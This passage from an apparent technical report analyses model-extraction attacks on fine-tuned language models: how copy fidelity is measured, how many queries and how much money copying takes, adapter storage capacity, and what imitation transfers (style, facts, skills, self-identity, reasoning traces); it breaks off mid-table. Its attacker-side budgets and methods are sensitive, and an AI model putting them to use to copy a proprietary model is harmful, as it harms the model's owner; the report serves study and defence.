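In the earlier example, the target answers "denied" 60% of the time, "approved" 30% and "pending" 10%. Two samples agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A perfect copy would therefore match the target only 46% of the time, so a study that reported this figure alone would make the copy look like a failure.

A sound study samples the target twice on each test prompt, then reports how well the two samples agree with each other and how well the copy agrees with the target. This comparison also works for text overlap. Liu and colleagues' best fidelity score was 0.349, but without a comparison between two of the target's own answers, it's hard to tell whether that is poor or typical of two versions of the same letter. Yang and colleagues found that their measure varied much less between runs of one model than between different models.

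A perfect copy would agree with the target about as often as the target agrees with itself, but an imperfect copy can agree more often. A copy that always answers "denied" would match the target 60% of the time, although it never approves a claim. Agreement above the target's self-agreement therefore suggests that the copy has lost some of the target's variety. At temperature 0, the target agrees with itself nearly 100% of the time, but the test then compares only each model's most likely answer.

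Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues measured 93.4% agreement when the attacker knew everything about how the clothing classifier was trained except its random choices. When they also fixed those choices, leaving only small variations in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose to just 93.7%. Their networks started from random weights, so copies that start from the target's own base probably vary less.

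### Why judges favor style

For open-ended answers, many studies ask people or another language model which of two answers is better. A judge notices tone, layout and length immediately, but finding a wrong policy clause takes knowledge and time. Good writing and good content usually go together, so judging by style is a reasonable shortcut until someone trains a model to imitate a style. The best-known example of this shortcut failing is the high ratings crowdworkers gave the ChatGPT imitators of 2023. Model judges can pick up the same shortcut because they learned from human writing and often from human ratings.

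Win rates would compress differences in capability even if judges ignored style. Return to the invented copy with 61% accuracy and the target with 70%, and suppose that they write equally well. If the judge notices each wrong answer with probability d and otherwise picks at random, the copy's win rate is

½ + d × (0.61 − 0.70)/2

A judge who catches every error gives the copy a 45.5% win rate, while one who catches a third of them gives it 48.5%. If the untuned base, which has 40% accuracy, were taught to write in the target's style, the second judge would give it 45%. The copy has closed 70% of the accuracy gap and the restyled base none of it, yet their win rates with this judge differ by only 3.5 points. If the judge also favors longer answers, a small difference in length could reverse the order.

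Comparing answers of similar length and giving the judge a correct answer to check against would help. A restyled base is a useful control, because any advantage the copy has over it must come from something other than style.

A judge can also measure fidelity by picking which of two answers came from the target. If the copy were perfect, the judge would be right half the time. The discriminator in Ma and colleagues' training run was right far more often than that.

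## How many queries a copy needs

The attacks described so far used from 16 queries (LoRD's smallest test) to 10,000 (StolenLoRA). Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of query budgets. They ran six attacks against one target with 1,000 queries each, then repeated four of them with 100 queries and again with 10,000.

The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every copy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta made both models, but the smaller one isn't the base of the larger, so the copies lacked the head start an attacker gets by using the target's own base.

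The prompts came from the 100,000-prompt pool described earlier, 80% of which were real chat requests. Liu and colleagues put the pool in a fixed order and took the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 prompts, so each larger set included the smaller ones. QEDKS instead started with three seed questions and grew them to 1,000 queries by adding 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups to the target's answers. The researchers again used BERTScore to measure fidelity, on another 3,000 prompts from the pool.

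### Six attacks with 1,000 queries

The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school math. Repetition is again the share of repeated four-token sequences.

| Attack | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 58.47 | 85.06 | 61.12 | 0.338 | 12% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 58.64 | 84.84 | 61.10 | 0.337 | 12% |
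| Model Leeching | 63.35 | 77.48 | 61.05 | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 58.52 | 84.08 | 59.10 | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 46.40 | 84.46 | 57.41 | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 35.10 | 86.05 | 55.80 | 0.148 | 56% |

Four of the six attacks lead in at least one column, but none leads in all of them. GAD's copy was the best at math and by far the worst at general knowledge. Model Leeching came first on MMLU but last on GSM8K and fidelity.

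Many of the smaller gaps may be noise. Liu and colleagues trained a second plain copy with the same models and budget, as a baseline for another experiment. It scored 58.29% on capability, 2.8 points below the plain copy in the table, and 0.374 on fidelity, higher than every copy in the table. GAD trails on general knowledge, and Model Leeching on fidelity, by too much to dismiss as noise, but the order of the top four could easily change in a rerun.

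The ranking of the methods also changed with the models. In the part of the benchmark that tests defenses, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the copies started from the raw Qwen2.5-7B. With no defense, QEDKS reached 63.34%, against 57.68% for SODA and 57.62% for plain fine-tuning, and it also led on fidelity. A raw model has to learn to behave like an assistant, and QEDKS may simply have given it enough training to do so, since it uses a higher learning rate and a second pass through the data.

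### From 100 to 10,000 queries

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.70 | 61.10 | 60.54 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 | 61.12 | 61.44 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 | 61.05 | 56.30 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 | 59.10 | 57.69 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

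On these numbers, going beyond 100 queries brought little or no benefit. With a hundred times as many answers, SODA's accuracy rose by 0.6 points and Model Leeching's fell by 5.4.

The table doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a model. Plain fine-tuning used 32 answers per update, so 100 answers allowed only about three updates, and the result was almost certainly very close to the original Llama. Liu and colleagues don't report the 8-billion-parameter model's score before fine-tuning, but it was probably close to 60.70%. If so, an already competent chat model gained almost nothing from training on the answers of a larger model in the same family, which had no specialty to copy.

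The drop in fidelity at 10,000 queries is also hard to interpret. Repetition in the plain copy's answers rose from 12% to 46%, so the copy was probably getting stuck in loops, which would make its answers less like the target's. Training on more good answers shouldn't normally cause this. The researchers kept the same adapter settings at every budget, and a fault in the training seems more likely than a general rule that extra queries reduce fidelity. SODA's copy, which started from the plain copy, repeated itself nearly as much (41%).

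The loss of fidelity in Model Leeching is easier to explain, because more training on bare answers makes the copy write less like the target.

A more useful experiment for an owner deciding how many queries to allow per customer would be to fine-tune a target on a narrow skill, start the copy from the same base, and plot how much of the gap between the base and the target the copy closes at each number of queries.

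### Why some behavior takes more queries

A specialized model's behavior depends partly on rules that apply to many requests and partly on separate facts. Rules can sometimes be learned from few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) uses toy models to show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. For instance, if an insurer might be using any of 1,024 letter layouts, a single letter can provide the 10 bits needed to identify the layout. Further letters then reveal nothing more about it.

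A copy can learn an arbitrary fact, such as the phone number of a regional claims office, only if the fact appears in the answers, usually more than once. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, put random eight-digit numbers in a small Qwen model's fine-tuning data and trained on the data three times. Each number contained 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 of those bits when the number appeared once in the data, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

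If a behavior needs m examples and turns up in a share q of the attacker's prompts, the attacker needs about

N = m / q

queries. For a fact that needs 16 appearances and comes up in one claim in 500, that makes 8,000 queries if the prompts look like the company's real traffic. An attacker who suspects that the fact matters can put it in one prompt in 20 and needs only 320. Prompts unrelated to the target's specialty have the opposite effect. If nine in ten are irrelevant, a budget of 10,000 does roughly the work of 1,000.

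A copy needs more queries when it has more behaviors to reproduce, even if one example of each is enough. With 1,500 random claims, the attacker has a 95% chance of seeing a given one-in-500 case at least once. But if the insurer has 20 such cases, the chance of seeing all of them is only about 36%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 claims.

These rare cases barely affect an average score. Donoway and colleagues point out that what a model learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to its expected performance. Getting a one-in-500 case wrong every time lowers a copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which most tests couldn't detect. A copy's score can therefore level off long before the copy has learned the owner's special rules.

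The owner's training may also have added less than its results suggest. *Excess Description Length* and *Bits That Count* both distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model something new from fine-tuning that draws out an ability it already had. In the second case, a copy trained from the same base starts with that ability, and a modest number of answers may be enough to bring it out.

A copy needs fewer queries when the answers are longer, because each answer contains more information to learn from. A classifier that picks one of 200 bird species gives at most 7.6 bits per query (log₂ 200). A letter of several hundred words contains far more, though much of that is wording that won't recur in another letter.

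### How much an adapter can hold

One way to put a scale on all this is to compare the information an adapter can store with the information in the target's answers. Take a model with 32 layers and a rank-8 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each. Every matrix needs two thin ones of 4,096 by 8, so the adapter has

32 × 4 × 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 8,388,608

parameters, or about 8.4 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses an estimate of 2 bits of storage per parameter, which gives 16.8 million bits, or 2.1 megabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the figure at about 3.6 bits, but for whole models trained from scratch.

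Tan and colleagues measured adapters directly. They drew sequences of 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048, so that each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Nobody can predict random tokens. If a trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), it can encode the sequence in −log₂ p(x) bits, and any saving below 704 must come from memory:

memorized bits = max( 0, 704 + log₂ p(x) )

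Sequences were added until the total number of bits stored stopped growing. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning.

How much an adapter stores per parameter depends heavily on where it sits. The four square matrices in the example have the usual shape of a model's attention matrices, which let it draw on earlier words. An adapter on attention alone stored 2.03 bits per parameter on the tiny model and 0.53 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. An adapter of similar size on the MLP layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06 and 2.27. The attention result on Qwen was sensitive to the learning rate, and all the figures were still rising when training stopped, so they are lower bounds.

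LoRA rank also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how it affects storage per parameter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that total storage grows with rank but that lower ranks can store more per parameter. Tan and colleagues found the reverse with random tokens, measuring 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.40 at rank 16.

Thinking Machines' rule of thumb is that answers contain about 1 bit of information per token, the typical loss of a language model on new text. An 800-token letter would then contain about 800 bits.

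| Storage estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of the example adapter | 800-token answers with as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 4.4 million bits | 5,600 |
| Thinking Machines | 2 | 16.8 million bits | 21,000 |
| Best adapter measured by Tan and colleagues | 3.40 | 28.5 million bits | 36,000 |
| Whole models, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 30.2 million bits | 38,000 |

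Ten thousand letters contain about 8 million bits. By the 2-bit estimate, the copy's adapter could memorize all of them word for word and have half its capacity left, so capacity shouldn't limit the copy. By the lowest estimate, it could memorize just over half of them. If each answer includes a reasoning trace and runs to 8,000 tokens, ten thousand answers contain 80 million bits, almost five times the adapter's capacity by the 2-bit estimate.

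Even then, the attacker's adapter doesn't need to store every word of the outputs. Thinking Machines found that adapters past their capacity learn less efficiently, but their training loss doesn't hit a hard floor. In a test by the hosting company Baseten (2025) on writing clinical notes, a rank-8 adapter still matched full fine-tuning with 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while a rank-4 adapter showed the first signs of reaching its capacity.

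The table doesn't give a minimum number of queries. The secret adapter could hold 16.8 million bits, as many as 21,000 answers contain, but its owner may have used only a small part of that capacity, so an attacker may need fewer answers to copy it. Thinking Machines estimates that common reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for right answers, supply at most about 1 bit per attempt. At that rate, training on 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each adds no more than about 320,000 bits, which an attacker could collect from 400 answers.

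A set of 400 letters might not be enough either, because most of the bits in a letter concern that letter's wording. Donoway and colleagues separate these bits from the rest by encoding each answer with the copy as it stands just before training on that answer, adding up the bits, and subtracting what the finished copy would need to encode the same answers. The difference is the excess description length.

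Suppose the copy needs 1,200 bits to encode the first letter, and that this number falls steadily to 800 by the 2,000th letter and then stays there. Encoding all 2,000 letters during training takes 2 million bits. The finished copy would need 1.6 million for the same letters, so the copy learned about 400,000 bits that help with other letters. Once the number of bits per letter stops falling, more queries of the same kind add little. An attacker can see this during training without extra queries to the target.

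Copying an adapter packed with unrelated facts does require a minimum number of queries, because the answers have to carry at least as much information as the attacker wants to recover. At 1 bit per token, recovering 16.8 million bits of arbitrary facts would take about 21,000 letters. Text full of account numbers carries more than 1 bit per token, so the true minimum would be lower.

Spare capacity doesn't guarantee a good copy. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compares a rank-32 adapter with full fine-tuning on conversations that follow a multi-step procedure. The adapter reached a lower loss on unseen conversations (0.81 against 0.89), yet the fully fine-tuned model behaved better. The paper's explanation is that the adapter learned local wording but didn't learn to keep track of where the conversation stood. The loss figures alone don't establish this, because although the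 adapter's loss on late turns rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with further training, it was still below the 1.00 that full fine-tuning reached. The comparison does show that an attacker can't judge a copy of a multi-step assistant by its loss alone.

### What the queries cost

Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 queries of 200 tokens each and gets answers of 800 tokens. That makes 2 million tokens of input and 8 million of output. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the open model Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens of input, $0.60 for output and $0.44 for training. The answers cost

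2 × $0.195 + 8 × $0.60 = $5.19

and one training pass over all 10 million tokens costs $4.40, for a total of $9.59. If the answers run to 8,000 tokens because they include reasoning traces, the queries cost $48.39 and a training pass $36.08, or $84.47 together.

Kimi K3, the base of Harvey's legal model Tenet, is far larger and costs more. Fireworks charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens and $32.55 per million training tokens. The table also includes a leading proprietary model for contrast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

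| Model and seller | 10,000 short answers | One training pass | 10,000 answers with traces | One training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines | $5.19 | $4.40 | $48.39 | $36.08 |
| Kimi K3, Fireworks | $126 | $326 | $1,206 | $2,669 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | $336 | depends on the copy's base | $3,216 | depends on the copy's base |

The first two rows use the price of the plain base model. The owner of a customized version can charge whatever customers will pay, so the costs in the query columns could be much higher. Real legal work also involves far more than 200 tokens of input. Including a 50,000-token case file with every query would add about $1,500 to the Kimi K3 query cost, and more than $16,000 to each training pass if the attacker trained on the whole file.

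An attacker also has to write the prompts and test the results, and the first attempt at training may fail. Retraining a small model is cheap because the attacker pays for the target's answers only once. With the short Qwen3-8B answers, trying ten learning rates instead of one would add about $40.

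## Style, facts and skills: what imitation transfers

How much an attacker gets for this money depends on how much a model can learn from another model's answers. In the best-known study of this question, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had picked up its style but little of its knowledge or problem-solving ability. Many developers in 2023 had believed that these models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The Berkeley group's explanation implies that a company selling a public base model with private fine-tuning has more to fear from copying than OpenAI did.

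### The Berkeley study

The team trained copies from the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. For broad imitation, they didn't have to query ChatGPT because its users had already posted many of its answers online. They combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chat servers.

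About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The prompts left out programming because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check it. Ratings leveled off quickly as the team added training data.

On four tests with correct answers, however, copies trained on the broad data did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes did worse, even with more data. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Scores rose steadily as the base model got larger.

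The copies had learned how ChatGPT writes. The last column of the table below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows roughly the best result a copy could get.

| Measure | Plain LLaMA | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 80M | Copy, 150M | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
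| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The smallest of these training sets was enough to teach the tone, and the largest closed 68 points of the 70-point gap in list use. In one example, the team asked how a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the copy's was confident and completely wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

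Local imitation, which copies a model's behavior on one task, worked much better than broad imitation. ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, and separately summarized 200,000 passages. The models trained on those summaries were tested on news articles, and each summary they wrote was scored by the words it shared with a reference summary.

| Training data | Questions, 7B | Questions, 13B | News summaries, 7B | News summaries, 13B |
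|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Targeted | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

With the 13-billion-parameter base, targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on the questions, while broad data lowered the score by 5 points. Both kinds of data helped on news summaries, and with the smaller base, broad data did almost as well as targeted data. Summarizing an article requires few facts beyond those in the article, so the copy may have mostly needed to learn to follow instructions.

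Training on 6,000 questions probably taught the copies to retrieve facts LLaMA had already learned and to state them in the form the test accepts, rather than teaching them many of the tested facts. Answer format may also explain some of the drop with broad data, because the test requires an exact match and people's conversations with ChatGPT contain much longer answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspected this kind of conflict between the conversational data and the benchmarks.

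### Guessing and forgetting

Gudibande and colleagues adopted a view they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. On this view, imitation data a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data couldn't be expected to make up for everything LLaMA lacked.

They also warned that training a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. The loss function shows why. Suppose the insurance model's letters cite a policy clause that the copy's base has never seen, and that ten clause numbers look equally plausible. If the copy gives probability u to saying that it doesn't know, and divides the rest equally among the ten, its loss on the clause number is

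log [ 10 / (1 − u) ]

which is lowest when u = 0. Until the copy has memorized the right clause, training pushes it to name one of the ten and never admit ignorance. It may then do the same on claims that weren't in the training data.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They split crowd-written answers into claims and checked whether the base could recall each claim by asking about it in several ways. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, in which the base knew all, half or none of the factual claims. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people.

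| Training claims the base knew | People it declined to describe | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained on familiar claims learned to refuse often. It also gave less correct information in total, so some of its accuracy came from caution. A training set in which half the claims were unfamiliar did about as much harm as one in which all were, so guessing didn't increase in proportion to the share of unfamiliar claims.

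A habit of guessing can explain some errors after fine-tuning, but training on new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

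To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. With a million invented places, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. The two drops should have been similar if learning unknown facts simply taught the model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Their experiment doesn't rule out guessing in Becker and colleagues' setting, where the models wrote about people they may never have had many stored facts about.

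What a copy learns also depends on which layers the attacker trains. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format but picked up 1% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, it picked up 94%, about the same as when they trained every layer. An attacker who put an adapter only on the attention layers might therefore reproduce the target's style but few of its facts.

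### When the target and the copy have the same base

The 2023 result still seems to hold for broad imitation of a stronger general-purpose model. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama apparently gained almost nothing from training on a 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers. Reasoning traces seem to be an exception, which the next section covers.

The ChatGPT imitators fell short mostly because LLaMA was weaker than ChatGPT's own base model. Someone imitating a customized public model can start from the same base, which removes that gap. Gudibande and colleagues considered companies that combine off-the-shelf models with private fine-tuning data "comparatively more vulnerable to imitation", and wrote that someone with an equally good base could easily mimic another model's persona and behavior. They didn't test this, and a company's private data may also contain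 facts that the base doesn't know.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, come close to the missing test. Their teacher and student start from the same model, and the teacher then learns something extra. For facts, they used tables that assign a random digit to each pair of digits, so that nobody can work out one entry from the others. For a skill, they used calculations with branches, such as

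(a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)

where each ∘ means looking up the answer in a table. The student already knew most of the tables and could work through a chain of lookups from left to right. It couldn't solve one branch, set the result aside, solve another and combine the two.

The first experiments used on-policy distillation with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over four base models, students of the teacher with the extra skill solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither teacher nor student had trained on. Control students, whose teacher had learned nothing extra, solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra facts correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those facts.

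Facts transferred poorly because training used reverse rather than forward divergence. A student that has never seen a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, which reverse divergence barely penalizes and forward divergence penalizes heavily. The table shows accuracy on the new facts for two of the models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse divergence, student's text | 10.95% | 32.95% |
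| Forward divergence, student's text | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Forward divergence, teacher's text | 54.05% | 93.00% |

The bottom row is closest to what a text-only attacker does, since ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers approximately minimizes the forward divergence. The attacker doesn't see the teacher's probabilities, but this should make little difference for a fact the teacher has learned well. If the teacher gives the right digit a probability near 1, the sampled digit carries nearly all the information. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable way to copy facts, and the newer on-policy methods could be worse at it, depending on the divergence they use.

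The student learned the skill better from its own text than from the teacher's. With forward divergence, the Gemma student needed 13.7 bits to encode a correct solution after training on its own text, compared with 17.4 after training on the teacher's. A text-only attacker can still learn a skill from the target's worked solutions, but may need more of them.

The experiment also shows why prompts matter more for facts than for skills. Students applied the skill to patterns they hadn't practiced, so a copy of the insurance model trained on some disputed claims might learn to handle others. But it can reproduce an arbitrary fact only if the fact appears in an answer it was trained on or was already in the base model.

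Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with real material, using only reverse divergence. They trained a Qwen3-4B teacher on 809 questions about events and other facts from 2026, after which it answered 84.55% of them correctly. The student scored 11.25% before distillation and 9.64% after it, even though the same questions were used as distillation prompts. On competition math, a second teacher scored 43.78%, and its student improved from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 of the 201 test problems and about a quarter of the gap. The math result is weaker than it looks, because the facts teacher's student also gained 4 problems, although that teacher was worse at math than the student was before distillation. Tang and Yang did not test forward divergence, so it is unknown how many of the 2026 facts ordinary fine-tuning would have transferred.

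### What the owner's training put there

How much of this applies to a particular target depends on how its owner trained it. An adapter can store many facts, but the owner's training may not teach it that many.

Tan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by training the same adapter with each on a task in which some records contained a random secret number. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. GRPO rewards answers that the model produces, and the model almost never produced a secret by chance. Even for the secrets that appeared most often in the data, at most 10 of 1,536 sampled answers were right.

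If the owner improved the target mainly by reinforcement learning, it should therefore contain new skills but few new facts, which makes it easier to copy. A target fine-tuned on private records may contain many facts, and the attacker has to ask about each one. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, ordinary fine-tuning also stored about three times as much information about its specific training examples as GRPO did.

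Some facts may not appear in a model's answers even when the attacker asks the right question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three open chat models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers for correctness using the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

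Nobody can train a copy on an answer the target never writes. But the target's customers don't get that answer either, so a competitor loses little by not having it. If the fact came from the public base, the copy already has it in its weights. The copy would lack only the hidden facts that the owner added. Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary chat models, so their 9% doesn't measure how many of those there are.

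A good average score can hide what a student model has lost. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that a student has kept its teacher's ability if it matches the teacher's main score. Mansurov and colleagues found that training on sampled text preserves a teacher's broad properties better than behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, such as certain refusals.

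A fine-tuned model's answers may also expose its private training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered parts of such data from fine-tuned models in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, and had more success when they knew the true base model. They assumed an attacker who could see token probabilities and already knew some of the data.

### Habits and identity

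A copy can learn conversational habits as well as tone and layout. *Asking Back* (2026) trained students from three model families on the answers of a Llama teacher with deliberate conversational habits, such as ending with a request for clarification. Two of the habits shared no wording or sentence pattern, and both transferred to all three families. A student built on OLMo showed a strong version of one habit at 80.9% of the teacher's rate and a weak version at 179.2%. Such exaggeration would make a copy recognizable without making it more faithful.

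A copy may even call itself by its teacher's name. Zhong (2026), in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, collected various models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. Zhong then trained small adapters on the remaining answers and asked the resulting models 22 questions about who they were, sampling eight answers to each.

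OLMo-3-32B, a base model, identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on answers written by people and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. It identified itself as GPT in 45.5% of samples after training on the human answers and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect on how it identified itself.

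This differs from the subliminal learning described earlier, which depends heavily on a shared base, because OLMo has a different base from Claude and GPT-4o. Zhong's explanation is that OLMo's pre-training text already included many AI-written answers, along with the names of the models that wrote them. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's pre-training data, and DeepSeek only 65,831 times. Training on Claude's answers makes the model write like Claude, and it has already learned from pre-training that a writer with this style says it is Claude.

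Other results fit this account. The effect was generally stronger in base models with more recent pre-training data, and Pythia, whose data predates ChatGPT, didn't show it. The trained models also tended to name older and better-known versions than the ones whose outputs they were trained on. When Zhong had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting, the effect almost disappeared in two of three chat models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of 66 points remained, so something besides surface style must have contributed. Zhong ran each setup only once, and the results varied widely among models that already had chat training.

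A private model like Tenet probably wouldn't pass on its name in this way, because a public base would have seen little or none of its text. A copy might instead give the name of a famous model that writes similarly. Zhong notes that Tenet's own base, Kimi K3, sometimes says it is Claude when asked in English. Adversarial questions can also make models misidentify themselves. *STEMMA* (2026) reports success rates from 0% to 82%, depending on the model.

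A model can learn to identify itself as another model without adopting that model's opinions. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen chat model called itself Claude in 40.3% of samples, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. Zhong also asked it 20 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. It described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, while Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested". The model had little chance to learn how Claude handles such topics, because its training data contained everyday questions.

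## Copying reasoning from a few thousand traces

Models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT barely improved on tests whose answers can be marked right or wrong. In early 2025, two research groups each got large gains on such tests with about a thousand training examples that contained reasoning traces as well as answers.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them about math, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They narrowed these to 1,000 by removing badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then sampling across subjects with a preference for long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary public chat model, on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

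*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same chat model and used 817 math problems selected from tens of millions. The solutions came from people, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and smaller models, so LIMO isn't a copy of any single teacher. DeepSeek had trained its own students on about 800,000 examples from R1. The table compares the percent accuracy of the three approaches on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

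| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as scored in *s1* | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as scored in *LIMO* | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, so s1 closed 70% of the gap between its starting model and its teacher. The AIME figures are rough, though. Each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and the same untuned Qwen model scored 26.7% in one paper and 16.5% in the other. A later table by Muennighoff and colleagues lists R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 58.3%, not 72.6%.

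*s1* had to generate 59,029 traces to choose 1,000, because its selection relied on the length of each trace. A student trained on 1,000 traces picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for one trained on the selected traces. The selected examples contain 4.7 million tokens, which would cost about $70 at Fireworks' output price for Kimi K3. The full collection would cost about $3,200 at the same price, with an average of about 3,600 tokens of reasoning per question.

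### Wrong solutions teach almost as well as right ones

The s1 team's automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but the team kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested how much correctness matters. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. A checking program found that 22,222 solutions reached the right answer and 25,778 did not. The researchers trained some students only on the right solutions and others only on the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on five math tests after ordinary fine-tuning.

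| Student | Before training | Right solutions only | Wrong solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
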